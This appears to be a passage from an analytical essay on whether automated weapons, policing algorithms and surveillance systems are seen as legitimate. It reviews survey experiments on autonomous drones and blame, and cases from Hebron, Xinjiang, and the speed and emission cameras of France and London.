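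*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how the work was divided between a machine and a human. Greater autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable, but it lowered interpersonal trust, the kind people normally place in another person. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the human operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

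The result on reliability seems to conflict with the guesses of 55 and 37 per cent in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. This may be because people asked to compare two drones look for a difference, and a human pilot sounds safer. Americans may believe only weakly that machines are less reliable, which would also explain why a little information changed so many answers.

When people blame the operator less, they may blame the machine more. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found that in examples from driving, medicine and the military, more blame for either the human or the machine meant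 less for the other. Blame depended most on which of the two had broken a rule.

Other experiments suggest that humans escape less of the blame. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described a military robot that kills a civilian. People blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but its sophistication made little difference to how much they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation. People may excuse an operator who had little control over the machine more readily than someone whose job was to make it safe.

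Being part of a military chain of command can also protect a human from blame. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked people to judge a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. An AI system, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to decide whether to launch it. Most respondents thought all three should launch, but they assigned blame differently. They more readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

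These studies mostly examine how people divide blame among operators, supervisors and machines. A farmer in Waziristan who doesn't know the name of a drone pilot would be more likely to blame the United States, or the Pakistani government for helping it. If software had chosen the target, he would still hold the same two governments responsible, so shifting blame from an operator to a machine may not help either of them.

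### Opinion outside the United States

General polls have found that most people oppose autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 people polled in late 2018 opposed them and 22 per cent supported them. In India, 50 per cent supported them and 37 per cent opposed them, while Israelis were evenly split at 41 per cent each. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent opposed them in a December 2020 poll covering 28 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned that poll.

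A more recent survey found more acceptance, though its wording probably explains part of the difference. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a "defense system" that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

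Respondents in every country rated the system that killed without human intervention lowest, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question called it a defence system and its victims enemy units, which presumably made it more acceptable than if the question had described weapons that choose whom to kill.

Moral objections also had limited influence on these ratings. People who told Jungherr and colleagues that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control were less supportive of the autonomous system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly. People who thought AI was dangerous were somewhat more supportive than others. They may want their own country to have any powerful technology that its enemies are developing, although the survey cannot test that explanation.

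*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether the American results on error rates hold elsewhere, using an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Sensitivity to mistakes is evidently not limited to Americans or to scenarios with terrorists as targets.

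People's judgement of an attack depends partly on who carries it out. In Brookings' *What makes a drone strike "legitimate" in the eyes of the public?*, 909 French and 914 American respondents rated imaginary drone strikes by different countries. Both groups considered strikes by their own country more legitimate, and the preference was stronger among Americans. This experiment did not involve autonomous weapons, but it suggests a problem with all the other experiments, because respondents who imagine their own side using a weapon may be much more forgiving than the people it is aimed at.

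### The missing opinions of people under attack

Researchers have rarely asked people who live under automated weapons what they think of those weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only 29 concerned security, and more than a quarter of the 251 covered the United States. Jungherr and colleagues note that none of their nine countries was in an active war, so Ukrainians, for example, are missing.

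In a 2015 survey that asked people to imagine being the target, 60 per cent said they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones, as Biały and colleagues report. The survey had over 1,000 respondents from 54 countries but was not representative of those countries, according to Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*. Few respondents can have expected either kind of attack, so the answers are better evidence of which prospect sounds worse than of how people react to a real attack.

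The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a man in Gaza called Ali who believes that Israeli AI systems have marked him as a potential threat. He goes online only in short bursts and takes strict security precautions. Ali cannot know whether any program has flagged him, and his account does not show how common such fears are. But his belief has changed his behaviour, much as rumours of tracking chips changed people's behaviour in Waziristan. He mainly describes the danger of being marked, and might be just as afraid if he thought an intelligence officer had marked him.

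### Experiments on algorithmic policing and courts

Experiments on the police have produced results similar to those on drones. In *Artificial Fairness?* (2021), Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues asked people online to judge police decisions made by either an officer or an algorithm. Participants considered the same decision less fair and less appropriate when it came from an algorithm. But people who read about an algorithm's decision that turned out well trusted it more, and those who trusted it more also tended to support police algorithms in general.

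People's responses also depend on who uses the software. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023) gave 4,200 Americans descriptions of AI in law enforcement. Respondents preferred its use by a local sheriff to its use by the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Reading that the agency had the money and expertise to use the software properly made no difference. Familiarity with a local force may therefore increase legitimacy more than competence does, at least when people are judging a short description.

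Tyler's theory predicts that people will resent a machine judge because it cannot hear them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Americans rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave an understandable decision. An AI judge that did both could seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Doubts that the AI would be accurate and thorough explained more of the gap than doubts that it could understand the person before it.

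Designers can make automated punishment more acceptable by offering hearings and explanations, but these would help little in a war. An army could hardly invite a suspected militant to a hearing before attacking him, and explaining why the software flagged him would show other militants what to avoid.

### Weaker outrage or a special insult

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that being killed by a machine is a special affront to human dignity. They say a soldier can understand what it means to kill someone and may decide not to, while a program treats the victim as a data point and cannot respond to a plea for mercy. If targets see it this way, automated killing should cause more backlash than the same killing by a person.

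Research on discrimination points in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, people read about companies whose hiring decisions disadvantaged women. They were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. The eight experiments included over 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway, according to Gaskell's *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*.

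People were also less likely to think the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues suggest that weaker outrage could make it harder to organise against systemic discrimination. A government that automates its coercion might therefore hope for fewer protests.

That hope would be risky, because the effect depends on what people think of whoever made the algorithm. Participants were more outraged when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the hiring algorithm. Palestinians, for example, may already believe that the Israeli army is hostile to them, and would have no reason to think its software is unbiased. The basic result is also uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found in four studies with 1,252 participants that people thought an algorithm was more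 motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

There is also good evidence that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and the military, and traced it partly to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People can have this aversion and still feel less outrage after a machine decides. A woman might not want a machine to decide whether her son goes to prison, but feel less personal hatred if a machine sends him there than if a sneering judge does.

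Support for the argument about dignity is weaker. In the survey of 1,037 Americans for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and being killed by a piloted one, though 41 per cent thought the autonomous killing less ethical. In a follow-up with 836 participants from the main experiment, those who cared most about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Many seem to have set this concern aside once they learned that the piloted drone made more mistakes.

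A related claim is that AI weapons lead the attacker's public to see targets as less human, and so make that public more willing to kill them. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, points out that nobody had tested this and describes an experiment with Americans and Israelis that would. The experiment would not show whether the targets themselves feel dehumanised, because it concerns only how the attacking side sees them.

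The experiments give little reason to expect a large backlash from automation alone, but they do not rule one out. An American imagining a drone strike in Nigeria has lost nobody, whereas a father whose son was killed may care a great deal whether a human made the decision. Automation could add to his anger only if he knew that a machine had decided, and people under attack seldom know this.

### Face recognition in Hebron and at Qalandia

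People do know about automation when it scans their faces at a checkpoint. In Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank, tens of thousands of Palestinians live in an area under direct Israeli military control, alongside several hundred Israeli settlers. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints that residents must pass to reach their homes. Red Wolf scans their faces and compares them with a database that contains only Palestinians. A screen then shows a soldier whether to let the person through, stop them or detain them. If the software does not recognise a face, the soldiers can refuse passage, even to someone who lives nearby.

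Red Wolf influences whether a resident gets home, but soldiers carry out the decision. A soldier who has seen the same woman every morning for a year could once have waved her through. If he now waits for the system's result, she can no longer persuade him by explaining who she is.

Residents have objected mostly to the constant surveillance and the restrictions on their movement. Yaser Abu Markhyah, a father of four, told *The Washington Post* in 2021 that people no longer felt comfortable socialising because cameras were always filming them. He had stopped letting his children play in front of the house, and relatives from less closely watched areas avoided visiting. People living under drones described similar changes.

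Some Hebron residents also object to automation itself. In 2022, the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled device at a checkpoint that could fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, with software to help it track targets. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist, told *Haaretz* that the army was moving from human to technological control and using Palestinians as test subjects for its arms industry. Opponents of autonomous weapons predict that people will feel insulted in a way much like this. But Amro also worried that a malfunction could injure many people, and he had already campaigned against the occupation for years by then.

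Face recognition caused a different reaction at Qalandia, a large checkpoint between Ramallah and Jerusalem. NPR reported in 2019 that scanners there had greatly shortened the queues for Palestinian workers with Israeli permits. Some were pleased, though they could still object to needing a permit to cross. The scanners mainly saved them time, whereas the cameras in Hebron brought surveillance to people's front doors.

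Workers who expect a soldier at a checkpoint to treat them badly may prefer to deal with a machine. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that people similarly became more willing to accept an algorithm's medical decisions when they were worried about unequal treatment. A fast scanner could therefore make the checkpoint more bearable without convincing anyone that the army had a right to put it there.

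### Detention lists in Xinjiang

From 2017, China detained probably a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in the western region of Xinjiang. A program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials decide whom to investigate. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police visits, and alerted officers to people it flagged as suspicious. Human Rights Watch examined a police app connected to the platform for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The behaviour flagged as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having little contact with neighbours.

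These decisions were AI-mediated, because officials formally decided what to do with the people on the lists. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and 706 to criminal detention.

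The high share suggests that officials often treated an alert as sufficient reason to detain someone. Officers could expect trouble if they released a person who later committed a crime, but hardly any if they detained an innocent one. The share does not show that the software was accurate, because officials were under political pressure to detain people.

One former detainee told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall after his release. He told the police they had already let him go because he was innocent. They advised him to stay away from public places, so he mostly stayed at home. Speaking to a human being did not help him, because the officers treated the alarm as something they could not or would not change.

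Protest was far too dangerous for most people in Xinjiang, so we can't judge legitimacy from the lack of open resistance there. Exiles who can speak freely have talked mainly about missing relatives, the camps and the suppression of their religion. They describe the platform as part of how the state found people. Some would no doubt have been angry at any system that punished prayer, even if a police officer had heard every case in person.

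Automation still made the policy worse for residents. Without the platform, officials would have needed far more informers to watch as many people, and residents might have had a better chance of bargaining with a local officer or avoiding his attention. People who could not tell which habits would trigger an alert had to be cautious about almost everything.

### Broken cameras in France and London

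Drivers in France and Britain could express their anger much more safely. France introduced automatic speed cameras in 2003. A camera measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate, and a national processing centre sends the owner a fine. In July 2018, the government lowered the speed limit on most two-lane rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. That November, the yellow vest movement began as a protest against higher fuel taxes. In January 2019, the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that vandals had disabled nearly 60 per cent of the country's speed cameras.

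Most of this anger was probably about policy, because the cameras had already been issuing fines for 15 years. Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues (2020) also found that yellow vest protests were stronger in places where people commuted farther and where the lower speed limit affected more roads. Someone who drove 40 kilometres to work had a practical reason to dislike both the speed limit and the fuel tax, however the state enforced them.

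Many French drivers also accused the government of using cameras to make money. They suspected the motives of the people behind the machines even though the machines had none, much as participants in the hiring experiments judged an algorithm partly by the company that had made it.

London is a better comparison because the same technology enforced the policy before and after it became widely hated. Cameras have read number plates for the city's congestion charge since 2003 and for its Ultra Low Emission Zone since 2019. Software compares each plate with vehicle records, and the owner of an older, more polluting car must pay £12.50 a day to drive in the zone. In August 2023, the mayor extended the zone to all of outer London, where people depend more on cars. Between April and October of that year, the police recorded nearly a thousand reports of cameras damaged or stolen by vandals, some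 of whom called themselves Blade Runners.

If automation had been the main grievance, we would expect similar attacks on the cameras in central London many years earlier. Those cameras drew complaints, but no campaign of this size. The expansion extended the charge to people who had not paid it before, and many of them believed it was unfair to those who could not afford a newer car. Some opponents also feared surveillance, since cameras that identify polluting cars can record where any car goes.

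Automation probably made the protests more destructive, though it was not their main cause. Officials cannot stop every old diesel car in a city of nine million people, so a charge on this scale would have been very hard to enforce by hand. Cameras also stand unguarded at night, and someone who would never hit a traffic warden may be willing to cut a camera's cable or paint over its lens. France responded to the destruction partly by mounting new speed cameras on poles about four metres high, where they were harder to reach.
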